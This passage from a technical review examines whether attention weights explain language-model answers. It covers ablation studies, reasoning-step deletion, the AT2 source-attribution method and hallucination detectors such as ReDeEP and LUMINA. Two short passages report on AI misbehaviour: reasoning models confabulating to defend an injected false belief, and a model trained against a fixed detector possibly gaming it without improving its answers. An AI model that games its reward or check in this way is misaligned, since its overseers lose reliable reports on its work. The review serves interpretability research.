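|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 91.8% | 10.0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 89.7% | 58.5% |
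| OPT-1.3B | 81.7% | 84.0% |

Of the three models, the one whose attention fell least did best, and the one whose attention fell most did worst. Llama and OPT therefore differ in the direction attention would predict, although Dangal and Shakya say the opposite. Three models are too few to establish a link, especially as GPT-2 is much smaller, but these figures aren't evidence against one.

*Reasoning Models Confabulate to Defend Injected Beliefs About Their Own Requests* (2026) has clearer evidence that high attention to a word may not affect the answer. The researchers gave two reasoning models, with 7 and 14 billion parameters, a false belief about the topic of a request. In one example, the two topics were quarks and cellphones. With this belief, the 7B model's attention to the word for the true topic roughly tripled. Yet blocking all attention to that word made no difference, and both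 models kept to the false topic in every run.

Without the false belief, blocking the same word made both models lose the true topic in every run. Blocking random tokens that received the same amount of attention left the topic intact. The word was essential here even though it received less attention than it did with the false belief, when blocking it had no visible effect. Results at 0% or 100% can still hide smaller changes. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) warns that a measure near its ceiling can miss shifts in confidence that don't change the predicted token.

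A small share of attention also had a large effect. In normal runs, the last few prompt positions accounted for 6% to 8% of the attention to the true topic. Blocking that share made the 7B model lose the topic in 92% of runs, but the 14B model lost it in only 25%, because its earlier positions had also taken in the information.

### Attention to the steps of a chain of reasoning

When a model writes out its reasoning, the written steps become part of the context for the answer. Heavy attention to these steps might mean that the model is using their content, or that it tends to attend to that part of the text whatever it contains.

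To separate these possibilities, Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, compared each chain of reasoning with a copy that had its sentences shuffled. They measured attention from the final answer token to the reasoning at each layer of three small open models, using 50 examples per task. Their score is the drop in this attention for the real chain minus the drop for the shuffled one. The paper doesn't define the drop, which is presumably the fall from earlier to later layers. They treat a score of at least seven percentage points as a sign that the model attends to content, and a lower score as a sign that it attends to position.

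| Task | Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-8B | DeepSeek-R1 (7B distilled version) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (GSM8K) | 0 | 7 | 7 |
| Common sense (CommonsenseQA) | 3 | 15 | 8 |
| Science (ARC-Challenge) | 6 | 12 | 12 |
| Sentiment (SST-2) | 3 | 11 | 19 |
| Medicine (MedQA) | 2 | 5 | 3 |

The two larger models clearly respond more to shuffling than the smallest one. Basu and Chakraborty also conclude that DeepSeek-R1, the only one of the three they class as a reasoning model, has the largest gaps, but that is true only for sentiment. Its average gap is 9.8 points, compared with 10.0 for Qwen3-8B. The seven-point threshold falls between neighbouring values of 6 and 7, although they describe it as a natural break.

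The shuffled copy also contains the same sentences as the original, so it tests sensitivity to order more than to content. A model that read every step but ignored the order would have a gap near zero. Replacing the steps with equally long ones from another problem would test content more directly.

Basu and Chakraborty deleted one sentence at a time from the reasoning and asked the model to answer from the rest. On GSM8K, deleting a step changed Qwen3-0.6B's answer 55% of the time, even though shuffling the steps hardly affected its attention (its attention gap was zero).

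Basu and Chakraborty ran the same removal test on 16 larger models accessed through online services. On GSM8K, deleting a step changed the answer in 87.5% of cases for OpenAI's o4-mini, 8.8% for GPT-5.4 and 1.4% for Kimi-K2.5. Yet Kimi answered only 2% of these problems correctly without written reasoning and 96% with it. They call this scaffolding, meaning that the model needs to write steps but no particular step seems to matter.

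Some of these low figures have a simpler explanation. In the earlier problem about James's sprints, one step might work out that he runs nine sprints, and the next that nine times 60 is 540. Deleting the first step leaves 540 in the text, so the answer stays the same, even though the model may have needed the first step to write the second.

Redundancy can also hide a step's importance. If two lines of reasoning are each enough for the answer, deleting any one step leaves the other line intact, so the answer doesn't change. Basu and Chakraborty argue that redundancy is an implausible explanation for GPT-5.4's figure of 0.1% on sentiment because it would require at least 1,000 independent lines of reasoning, but two are enough to bring the figure to zero.

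In a smaller study of 15 problems, they found that the final answer token of a 1.5B model gave 29% of its attention to the reasoning and 71% to the question. The question's share may include the first token of the prompt, which is usually an attention sink. The logit lens showed the predicted answer settling at layer 7 of 28. They interpret this as the model deciding before it uses its reasoning, but that doesn't follow, because the final answer token comes after the whole chain and even its first seven layers can attend to every step.

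**Combining attention with gradients.** Maps of single tokens are hard to read for long chains. Xu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Fails Where Step Flow Breaks*, multiply each attention weight by the gradient of the loss, which measures how unlikely the model found the token it wrote:

$$I_{ij} = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H} \left| A^h_{ij}\, \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_i}{\partial A^h_{ij}} \right|$$

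The product estimates how much the loss at position $i$ would change if the head's weight on position $j$ fell to zero. A weight of 0.8 with a gradient of 0.05 scores 0.04, while a weight of 0.1 with a gradient of 2 scores 0.2. Xu and colleagues then rescale the scores and average them within each step to map how strongly one step affects another. Because they take absolute values, the map doesn't distinguish steps that made a token more likely from steps that made it less likely.

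In wrong solutions, the early layers attended mostly to the current step and little to the question. In the deep layers, the reasoning's influence on the final summary faded faster than in correct solutions. Xu and colleagues corrected both patterns while the models were writing, and accuracy rose in all five models they tested. This supports their diagnosis but doesn't show that attention alone explains the errors, because the correction for deep layers adds value vectors from the previous step directly to the residual stream.

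### Removing one word at a time

Jiang, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Know Which Words Steer Their Reasoning?*, apply leave-one-out to individual words in a chain of reasoning. They delete one earlier word and compare the model's predictions for the next word with and without it. In one example, the model's top prediction was "complete", at 14.4%, followed by "significant". When they deleted an earlier "and", "complete" fell to 8.5% and "significant" became the top prediction at 12.1%. They call "and" a pivot word here because deleting it changes which word the model would write.

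Pivot words received 1.7 to 4.1 times the average attention. Attention is therefore related to influence, but it isn't a reliable way to find the influential words. Asking the model isn't reliable either. The two Qwen3.5 models wrongly judged 31% to 80% of the time that deleting a pivot word would make no difference, and the two Gemma-3 models did so 11% to 46% of the time, depending on the task.

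To find words that affect a whole response, Jiang and colleagues delete each word $k$ of the prompt in turn and recalculate the probability of the response the model had already written:

$$\Delta_k = \left| L_{\setminus k} - L_{\text{full}} \right|$$

Here $L$ is the average log-probability per token, with and without the word. They then tried to improve answers by suppressing words that had a large influence but no bearing on the question. Their method takes the highest-ranked word that the model judges unnecessary, sets its keys and values to zero in every layer and generates the response again. For comparison, they suppressed either the 5% of prompt tokens that received the most attention or the 5% that received the least. The table gives the average percentage accuracy over five sets of questions.

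| Model | Nothing suppressed | Most attended 5% | Least attended 5% | One word, by influence and judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 67.5 | 66.8 | 68.7 | 71.4 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 76.2 | 74.2 | 76.1 | 77.6 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 69.9 | 68.9 | 70.1 | 71.4 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 78.5 | 67.9 | 77.2 | 79.6 |

Suppressing the most attended tokens made all four models less accurate, so it failed as a way of removing distractions. But it reduced accuracy more than suppressing the least attended tokens did, so attention evidently contains some information about which words an answer needs.

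Leave-one-out identifies the words an answer depends on much better than attention does. On GSM8K, Qwen3.5-4B scored 72.3% normally, 72.6% without the most attended 5% of tokens, and 44.2% without the single word that leave-one-out ranked highest. Gemma-3-12B scored 86.5%, 87.2% and 67.9% in the same three conditions. The highest-ranked word was probably often a number that the calculation needed, which is why the method also requires a judgement of relevance.

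That judgement has its own bias. The model is instructed that common function words are almost always filler, and Jiang and colleagues didn't test more neutral wording. Deleting a word also makes a sentence ungrammatical, which can change the next prediction for reasons unrelated to meaning. If "Paris" appears twice in a prompt, deleting either one may have no effect. Testing every word requires one run per word, which takes a lot of compute for long prompts. AT2, a method for tracing sources, uses a limited number of removals to learn how much weight to give each head.

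### Why a head attends where it does

Even a perfect measure of influence wouldn't explain why a head attended to a token. An attention map shows the weights computed from queries and keys, but not which information in the two vectors matched. It also doesn't show what the head added to the residual stream or how the feed-forward networks processed it.

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, developed a method at Anthropic to explain the match. They use sparse autoencoders, separately trained networks that break a residual stream vector into features. A feature is a recurring pattern that researchers can label by looking at the texts in which it is active. If the vector at the attending position is a sum of features $f_a$, and the vector at the attended position is a sum of features $g_b$, the score before the softmax (leaving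 out its scaling) is a sum over pairs:

$$q_i \cdot k_j = \sum_a \sum_b (W_Q f_a) \cdot (W_K g_b)$$

The calculation also includes a constant term and an error term for whatever the features miss. For the Olympic question, one large term might pair a query feature for "asks for a host city" with a key feature for "city that hosted the Games". A second calculation measures how much each head contributes to the connection between two features, which identifies the heads worth explaining.

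In one test, Claude 3.5 Haiku had to choose the year World War II ended from 1776, 1945 and 1865. Earlier tracing had shown only that the model answered "B" because it attended to option B. The new method showed that the important attention heads responded to a "correct answer" feature on the tokens of that option, particularly when the model was about to answer a multiple-choice question. Changing this feature on the options changed the model's answer. It is less clear how the model recognised 1945 as correct, because error terms obscured that part of the calculation.

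In another test, researchers asked a model whether a banana is yellow and, separately, whether it is red. For yellow, one group of heads attended from the colour word to "banana" and helped produce "Yes". For red, a different group attended between the same positions and helped produce "No". When the researchers weakened a "yellow" feature and added a "red" one in the queries of these heads, attention to "banana" shifted from the first group to the second and the answer changed to "No".

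An attention map averaged over heads could look much the same for a true and a false statement, although the heads are doing opposite things. If similar heads compare retrieved passages with what the model learned in training, strong attention to a passage could mean that the model has detected a contradiction, and not necessarily that it treats the passage as true.

The method explains scores better than it explains attention weights, which also depend on the scores at other positions. In the earlier softmax example, "Paris" had a score of 4 and received 0.844 of the attention. If the score for "Athens" rose from 2 to 6, the share for "Paris" would fall to about 0.12, even though its own score stayed the same. Kamath and colleagues can inspect the scores at other positions, but they have no automatic way to find which of those scores matter.

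**Attention to an apparently meaningless word.** *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the attended word does not itself explain the attention. In a text about a trip to Zambia, one head at "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" put 0.87 of its attention on the "a" in "we've had a real laugh". An earlier head had attended from "a" to the name of a Zambian nonprofit and added Zambia features at the position of "a". The later head responded to those features. When the researchers replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", its attention to "a" fell to 0.08.

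This head tends to connect things that don't belong together. In 98% of 185 test sentences that each listed four cities from one country and one from elsewhere, the country's name attended more to the foreign city than to any of its own. Luger and colleagues still consider this only part of what the head does, because many of its strongest examples in ordinary text don't fit the pattern.

A head can also have several unrelated functions. One early head helps measure the length of a line by attending from one line break to the previous one. It also joins the two tokens of a year such as 1776 and the pieces of a long word. A label based on one task, such as "retrieval head", may therefore describe only part of what a head does.

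### Tracing wrong answers in retrieval-augmented generation

Guo, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails*, use circuit tracing to include the steps that an attention map leaves out. They replace each feed-forward network in Llama-3-8B with a transcoder, a network that imitates it using features, and hold the attention weights at their observed values. Each feature then adds a separate term to the answer's score. They combine these terms by token into a graph where each node is a token at one layer and each edge shows how strongly one node contributes to another.

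They compared graphs for 500 correct and 500 wrong answers from each of HotPotQA, 2WikiMultihopQA and MuSiQue. The graphs for correct answers had longer paths and more connections, and depended less on a single central node. Correct answers also involved more activity in layers 8 to 18 (counting from 0), which are 28% to 59% of the way through the model, while wrong answers relied more on earlier layers. Qwen3-8B's graphs showed similar structural differences.

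These comparisons are between different questions, so the structure may reflect how hard a question is or how long the text is. Density, one of the paper's measures, is the number of edges divided by the number of possible edges. If every node has ten outgoing edges, density is 0.10 in a graph of 100 nodes but 0.05 in a graph of 200. The average number of connections per node doesn't automatically fall as the graph grows, and it was also higher for correct answers.

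Guo and colleagues studied how models handle misleading evidence, using 667 MuSiQue questions with both supporting and irrelevant passages. When the model answered correctly, more of the traced influence passed between tokens in the question, especially in layers 0 to 7 (3% to 25% of the depth). When it answered wrongly, more passed from the question to words in the answer that also appeared in the passages. They conclude that the model had matched the passages to the question's surface wording before working out its meaning.

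Their graphs start from the attention weights, so they can't show why the model attended to the wrong passage. To test the diagnosis, Guo and colleagues changed the weights directly. In the lower layers, they multiplied attention within the question by 1.5 and attention to the passages by 0.5. In the higher layers, they multiplied attention between the question and the generated text by 1.5. Accuracy rose from 56.5% to 61.6%, a gain of about 34 correct answers.

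The paper describes the last change as attention from question tokens to generated ones, but the question comes first and can't attend to later text. The change could work only if the generated tokens attended more to the question. The paper also gives no separate results for the three changes, so the gain could come from just one of them. Halving attention to the passages in the lower layers would probably do little harm by itself, because those layers made little use of the answer span in Sun and colleagues' tests.

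Unlike Dangal and Shakya's bias, these changes vary by layer and apply to both the question and the evidence. The gain shows that redirecting attention can affect answers, even though the original weights don't indicate which changes will help.

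## Combining heads to trace sources and flag unsupported answers

Deleting a passage and checking whether the answer becomes less likely tests the passage's influence more directly than reading attention weights, but it is slow. Testing 20 passages one at a time takes 20 extra runs of the model for every answer. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) presents AT2, a method that uses deletions on training examples to learn which attention heads predict influence. AT2 then scores the sources of new answers from attention alone.

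### Learning a coefficient for each head

Heads differ greatly in how useful they are for tracing an answer to its source. In one example, Phi-3.5-mini is asked for a kicker's shortest field goal in a report on an American football game. Head 4 in layer 19, about 60% of the way through the model, attends to the three distances the report gives for that kicker: 27, 21 and 25 yards. Head 22 in layer 6 (about 20%) and head 10 in layer 25 (about 80%) attend to apparently unrelated words, but a plain average over heads gives them the same weight as head 4 in layer 19.

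AT2 learns how much to rely on each head:

1. Take a question, its context and a sentence from the model's own answer, and divide the context into sources. In training, each source is a single token.
2. Delete each source with a probability of one half, by blocking attention to it in every layer and head.
3. Record the probability that the model would still write the same sentence.
4. Repeat this 32 times per example for 2,000 examples.
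5. Find the coefficients, one per head, with which attention best predicts the recorded probabilities.

If $M_h(s)$ is the attention mass that head $h$ gives to source $s$, averaged over the answer's tokens, and $\theta_h$ is the head's coefficient, the score of a source and the prediction for a deletion are:

$$\tau(s) = \sum_h \theta_h\, M_h(s), \qquad \hat f = \sum_{s \text{ left in}} \tau(s)$$

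The first sum covers every head in every layer. Training starts with equal coefficients, which give a plain average, and adjusts them to maximize the correlation between the predictions and the log-odds of the recorded probabilities, $\ln(p/(1-p))$.

Suppose a model with only two heads answers "Paris" to the Olympic question. Training gave head 1 a coefficient of 1 and head 2 a coefficient of 0.1, because deletions on other examples showed that head 2's attention is a weak predictor of influence.

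| | Paris passage | St. Louis passage |
|---|---|---|
| Attention mass, head 1 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Attention mass, head 2 | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| Plain average | 0.175 | 0.275 |
| Learned coefficients | 0.305 | 0.145 |

Averaging the heads identifies the St. Louis passage as the answer's source, while weighting them by the learned coefficients identifies the Paris passage. A researcher can test which is right by deleting each passage separately and checking how the answer changes.

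| Passages left in | Probability of "Paris" | Predicted by averaging | Predicted by learned coefficients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.90 | 0.450 | 0.450 |
| Paris only | 0.88 | 0.175 | 0.305 |
| St. Louis only | 0.30 | 0.275 | 0.145 |
| Neither | 0.28 | 0 | 0 |

Cohen-Wang and colleagues use two tests of this kind. The top-$k$ drop is the fall in the answer's log-probability after deleting the $k$ sources with the highest scores:

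$$\text{top-}k\text{ drop} = \ln p(Y \mid X) - \ln p(Y \mid X \text{ without the top } k)$$

Here $Y$ is the answer and $X$ is the input. Averaging would delete the St. Louis passage first, which gives a drop of $\ln 0.90 - \ln 0.88$, or about 0.02. The learned coefficients would delete the Paris passage first, which gives a drop of 1.10.

The other test, the linear datamodeling score, covers random deletions as well as the top sources. It is the Spearman correlation between the measured and predicted probabilities, which compares only their order. In the example, the score is 1.0 for the learned coefficients and 0.8 for averaging. Averaging does fairly well despite choosing the wrong passage, because it correctly predicts that the answer is most likely with both passages and least likely with neither. A method therefore needs to do well on both tests.

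### Accuracy, cost and pruning

Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested AT2 on summaries of news articles and three sets of questions, using Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-mini. It beat a gradient-based method and plain averaging, which did especially poorly with Phi-3.5-mini. AT2 did about as well as repeated deletion, which fits a separate linear model for each answer using dozens or hundreds of deletions. They found the same pattern when they traced the answers of a 7B version of DeepSeek-R1 to steps in its written reasoning.

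The coefficients also worked on tasks they were not trained on. Coefficients learned from Dolly 15K, a general instruction dataset, did about as well as those learned from the task itself. This may be because AT2 learns to predict the effect of a deletion, which researchers can measure on any text without human labels.

Once trained, AT2 scores a new answer in less than half the time of one ordinary run of Llama-3.1-8B, even if the software has to recalculate the attention weights. Repeated deletion needs at least 32 runs per answer for similar accuracy. But training AT2 takes 64,000 runs, the same number that repeated deletion would use on 2,000 answers at 32 runs each. AT2 therefore saves computation only when tracing more than about 2,000 answers from the same model.

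The depth of the useful heads varies by model. The largest coefficients were in the middle layers of Phi-3.5-mini but were spread fairly evenly across the layers of Llama-3.1-8B and the DeepSeek model.

AT2 can also improve answers. On HotPotQA, where each question needs two passages and the rest are distractions, Cohen-Wang and colleagues let the model answer once, kept only the passages with the highest AT2 scores, and had it answer again. Over 4,000 questions, this raised F1 more than selecting passages by plain averaging or with 32 deletions. They trained AT2 on HotPotQA for this experiment, so the gain might be smaller with general coefficients.

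Although the procedure keeps the passages that influenced the model's first answer, it may also keep evidence for other answers, because attention shapes the whole distribution over possible next words. If a model gives "Athens" a probability of 0.5 and "Paris" 0.4, it probably attends to the evidence for both. The Paris passage could then survive the pruning, which would give the model a chance to correct its answer if "Athens" was wrong. But this also makes attention less reliable for tracing the source of one particular answer.

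### Sources that hide each other

Deleting sources one at a time can miss the influence of redundant sources, just as it can with redundant reasoning steps. Suppose two passages name Paris as the host, and the model answers "Paris" with probability 0.9 if it has at least one of them and 0.1 if it has neither. Deleting either passage alone leaves the probability at 0.9, so both passages get a score of zero.

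Deleting random sets works better. With the first passage left in, the probability is always 0.9. With it deleted, the second is present half the time, so the average is 0.5. The first passage therefore makes an average difference of 0.4. If $n$ passages contain the same fact, the difference shrinks quickly:

$$\Delta = 0.8 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{n-1}$$

With five passages it is only 0.05. If a search returns five pages that repeat one fact, each page can look almost irrelevant. Training can have a similar effect, because a model that learned the answer in training may still give it without any of the passages.

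AT2 may still give all five pages high scores, since it scores a new answer from attention. But it adds those scores up, so it can't represent that the second copy matters only when the first is missing. Cohen-Wang and colleagues acknowledge that attention weights leave out such interactions between tokens. Their main results use the top-5 drop, which can reveal up to five redundant sources if the method ranks them all at the top.

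### ReDeEP and information lost after attention

Related methods try to detect hallucinations, which in this research usually means statements that the retrieved text contradicts or doesn't support. *ReDeEP* (Sun, Zang and colleagues, 2024) starts from the idea that a model hallucinates when it draws too little on the passages and too much on what it learned in training, and measures its use of each source with a separate score.

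The external context score begins with attention. For each head, it takes the 10% of context tokens that receive the most attention from the current token, averages their vectors from the last layer, and compares the result with the current token's own last-layer vector:

$$E^h_n = \cos\left(\frac{1}{|I|}\sum_{j \in I} x^L_j,\; x^L_n\right)$$

Here $I$ is the set of selected tokens and $x^L$ is a vector from the last layer, $L$. A high score means the model is writing something similar in meaning to the text the head attended to. The score doesn't depend on attention mass, so a head that puts only 1% of its attention on the context can still score highly.

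The parametric knowledge score, $P^\ell_n$, measures how much the feed-forward network in layer $\ell$ changes the predicted next word. It is the same calculation as the internal knowledge score in LFD. ReDeEP then combines the two in a regression:

$$\mathcal{H}_n = \alpha \sum_{\ell \in F} P^\ell_n - \beta \sum_{h \in A} E^h_n$$

$F$ is a chosen set of layers, $A$ is a chosen set of heads, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are positive weights. The hallucination score for the response is the average over all tokens. A faster version does the same with chunks of text, using a separate embedding model to compare them.

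In Llama-2-7B, 1,006 of the 1,024 heads had a higher external context score on truthful responses than on hallucinated ones. This count is weaker evidence than it looks because the heads' scores are far from independent. Every score compares the context with the same last-layer vector, so if truthful responses are closer in meaning to the retrieved text, almost any selection of context tokens would produce a difference. Calculating the score from randomly chosen tokens would show how much the attention adds to that difference.

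Sun and colleagues also replaced the attention scores of 32 copying heads, which tend to raise the score of whatever token they attend to, with random noise. This reduced the probability of truthful responses more than the same change to neighbouring heads in the same layers did. The copying heads evidently help to produce truthful responses, although the test doesn't show that their failure causes the hallucinations.

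To find out whether the heads had missed the evidence, Sun and colleagues divided the retrieved text into spans and found the one that received the most attention while Llama-2-7B was generating a hallucination. They then used GPT-4o to judge whether that span conflicted with the response, and it judged that it did in 77.5% of cases. They conclude that the model more often attends to the right text but loses the information afterward than fails to attend to it. If so, an attention map would highlight the right text in about three-quarters of these failures and give no sign of a problem. The exact figure is uncertain because they don't report how often GPT-4o would find a conflict in a randomly chosen span.

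### Detection or recognition of the task

The usual measure of a detector is AUC, the probability that it gives a randomly chosen hallucinated response a higher score than a randomly chosen truthful one. Random guessing gives 0.5. The table compares ReDeEP with the best of the other methods tested in the same paper. RAGTruth contains answers to questions, news summaries and descriptions of structured data, while Dolly (AC) contains summaries, answers and extracted facts.

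| Data | Model | ReDeEP, by token | ReDeEP, by chunk | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAGTruth | Llama-2-7B | 0.733 | 0.746 | 0.729 |
| | Llama-2-13B | 0.818 | 0.824 | 0.809 |
| | Llama-3-8B | 0.752 | 0.729 | 0.709 |
| Dolly (AC) | Llama-2-7B | 0.688 | 0.795 | 0.711 |
| | Llama-2-13B | 0.723 | 0.842 | 0.721 |
| | Llama-3-8B | 0.670 | 0.735 | 0.704 |

Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, reran the token version of ReDeEP on RAGTruth and evaluated its three tasks separately. ReDeEP did much worse on each task than on all three together.

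| Model | Descriptions of data | Questions | Summaries | All together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.395 | 0.636 | 0.577 | 0.732 |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.668 | 0.650 | 0.534 | 0.818 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.508 | 0.597 | 0.559 | 0.753 |

The reason is that the tasks differ in how often models hallucinate. Llama-2-7B hallucinated in 86% of its descriptions of data, 52% of its answers and 46% of its summaries. A detector can therefore do well overall by recognising the task. Dubanowska and colleagues tested a rule that flags every description of data and nothing else. Without examining the responses, it reached an AUC of 0.712, compared with 0.733 for ReDeEP and 0.5 for chance.

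ReDeEP also depends heavily on its settings. With Llama-3-8B, it scored 0.622 on Dolly when Dubanowska and colleagues tuned it on that data, but 0.501 with the settings from RAGTruth. Sun and colleagues themselves chose new settings for each model and dataset, using 1 to 11 heads and 1 to 30 feed-forward layers. For Llama-3-8B on RAGTruth, the token version used 30 of the 32 layers, which hardly fits the explanation that a few late layers add too much stored knowledge.

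Other detectors share this problem with ReDeEP. A simple classifier that Dubanowska and colleagues trained on Llama-2-7B's internal vectors scored 0.795 on RAGTruth but 0.514 on SQuAD, where ReDeEP scored 0.516. Detectors learn from labels, which may reflect patterns specific to one dataset, whereas AT2 learns from the measured effects of deletions.

*Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification for Hallucination Detection in RAG* (2026) reports that RAGTruth's annotators missed many hallucinated passages, so a detector that correctly flags one of them is penalized. RAGTruth++ corrects the labels for only 408 samples.

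### Later detectors

Later methods try to improve ReDeEP's scores or avoid choosing heads. *SEReDeEP* (Wang, 2025) replaces both scores with estimates of semantic entropy, which is high when a model would give answers with different meanings if asked the same question repeatedly. The paper reports accuracy gains of more than 3% over ReDeEP, but its results show gains of 1.5 to 2.8 percentage points in five comparisons and a loss of 1.2 points in the sixth. AUC changed by between roughly zero and 0.025.

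*LUMINA* (Yeh, Li and Mallick, 2025) runs the model once with the retrieved documents and once with random ones, and measures how much the predicted next words differ. A small difference suggests that the model is ignoring the documents. A second score measures how late in the network the prediction settles. Yeh et al. interpret later settling as a sign that the model is using knowledge from training. Neither score uses attention weights. The table compares AUC on RAGTruth and on HalluRAG, a set of questions about retrieved text. The last column gives the AUC for a method that uses only the model's uncertainty over several sampled answers.

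| Model | RAGTruth, ReDeEP | RAGTruth, LUMINA | HalluRAG, ReDeEP | HalluRAG, LUMINA | HalluRAG, uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.727 | 0.765 | 0.677 | 0.915 | 0.910 |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.806 | 0.857 | 0.765 | 0.917 | 0.783 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.750 | 0.745 | – | – | – |
| Mistral-7B | 0.762 | 0.769 | 0.787 | 0.990 | 0.919 |

LUMINA clearly outperforms ReDeEP on HalluRAG, although uncertainty alone does nearly as well for Llama-2-7B. The RAGTruth results again combine the three tasks. Yeh and colleagues checked their second score partly by confirming that it is higher for descriptions of data than for summaries. This difference makes sense if descriptions require more stored knowledge, but it also means the score could benefit from the same shortcut as the simple rule.

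Lookback Lens, an earlier detector, compares the average attention weight on the prompt's tokens with the average on the answer's tokens. If these are 0.002 and 0.006, the answer's share of the total is 0.75. A high share suggests that the model is no longer using the prompt. Binkowski, Adamczewski and Kajdanowicz (2026) argue in *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* that such methods partly measure attention sinks, because a sink among the answer's tokens draws attention away from everything else.

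The SinkProbe detector measures sinks directly. It averages the attention each token receives from later tokens, keeps the few highest averages in every head, and trains a classifier on them. The largest sink is almost always in the prompt, but the next few are often in the answer. Middle and final layers contributed most to the classifier. The signal seemed strongest where sinks had long value vectors, so these sinks may not be the kind that add almost nothing to a head's output.

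SinkProbe had the highest AUC in 23 of 28 combinations of models and datasets, though its lead was at most 2.2% in all but one of those. On SQuAD, the dataset that most resembles retrieval-augmented generation, its AUC ranged from 0.003 below Lookback Lens's to 0.022 above it. Binkowski and colleagues trained and tested it on the same dataset each time, so the results don't show whether it would work on new tasks. They also caution that sinks correlate with hallucination but may not cause it.

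Several newer systems extend these ideas:

- Hu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Semantic-level Internal Reasoning Graph*, use relevance propagation to link parts of the response to the text they came from, and report better overall results than earlier detectors on RAGTruth and Dolly.
- Furumai, Haruta and colleagues (2026), in *CORTEX*, compare a model's internal vectors with and without the documents to find which words of a long answer lack support.
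- *InterpDetect* (2025) calculates ReDeEP-style scores in a model of 0.6 billion parameters and reports that they can detect hallucinations by larger models.

The last result is useful in practice but weakens the original explanation. If a small model's scores can flag a large model's errors, they can't be measuring what the large model's heads lost. They may measure how well the response fits the text.

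*Hallucination-Aware Multi-Agent RAG via Internal Attention Rewards* (2026) uses a hallucination detector to train the model. The detector estimates the risk of hallucination from the length of selected heads' output vectors, and the reward includes that estimate. Because the detector stays fixed while the model changes, training could teach the model to lower the estimated risk without making its answers better supported.

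### Influence and support

A source that influenced an answer may not support it. Suppose a model reads the Athens passage, confuses 1896 with 1900 and answers "Athens". Deleting that passage would make the answer less likely, so AT2 should rank it highly, but citing it would be wrong. Conversely, a model that learned the answer in training may say "Paris" with or without the Paris passage, which fully supports the answer but has little influence on it.

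Cohen-Wang and colleagues define attribution as a source's influence on the response, and note that other researchers use the word for support, which they call corroborative attribution. They also suggest citing highly scored sources to help readers check a response. This works when the model has read its evidence correctly, but readers still have to compare the source with the claim.

Detectors based on how much a model uses its context have the same limitation. Llama-2-7B's wrong answer of "18 minutes" came directly from the retrieved document, so a high external context score would be unsurprising. *Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification for Hallucination Detection in RAG* avoids this problem by checking each claim against the retrieved text. This check can show whether a passage supports "Paris", but finding out whether the model used that passage still requires an intervention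 such as deleting it.
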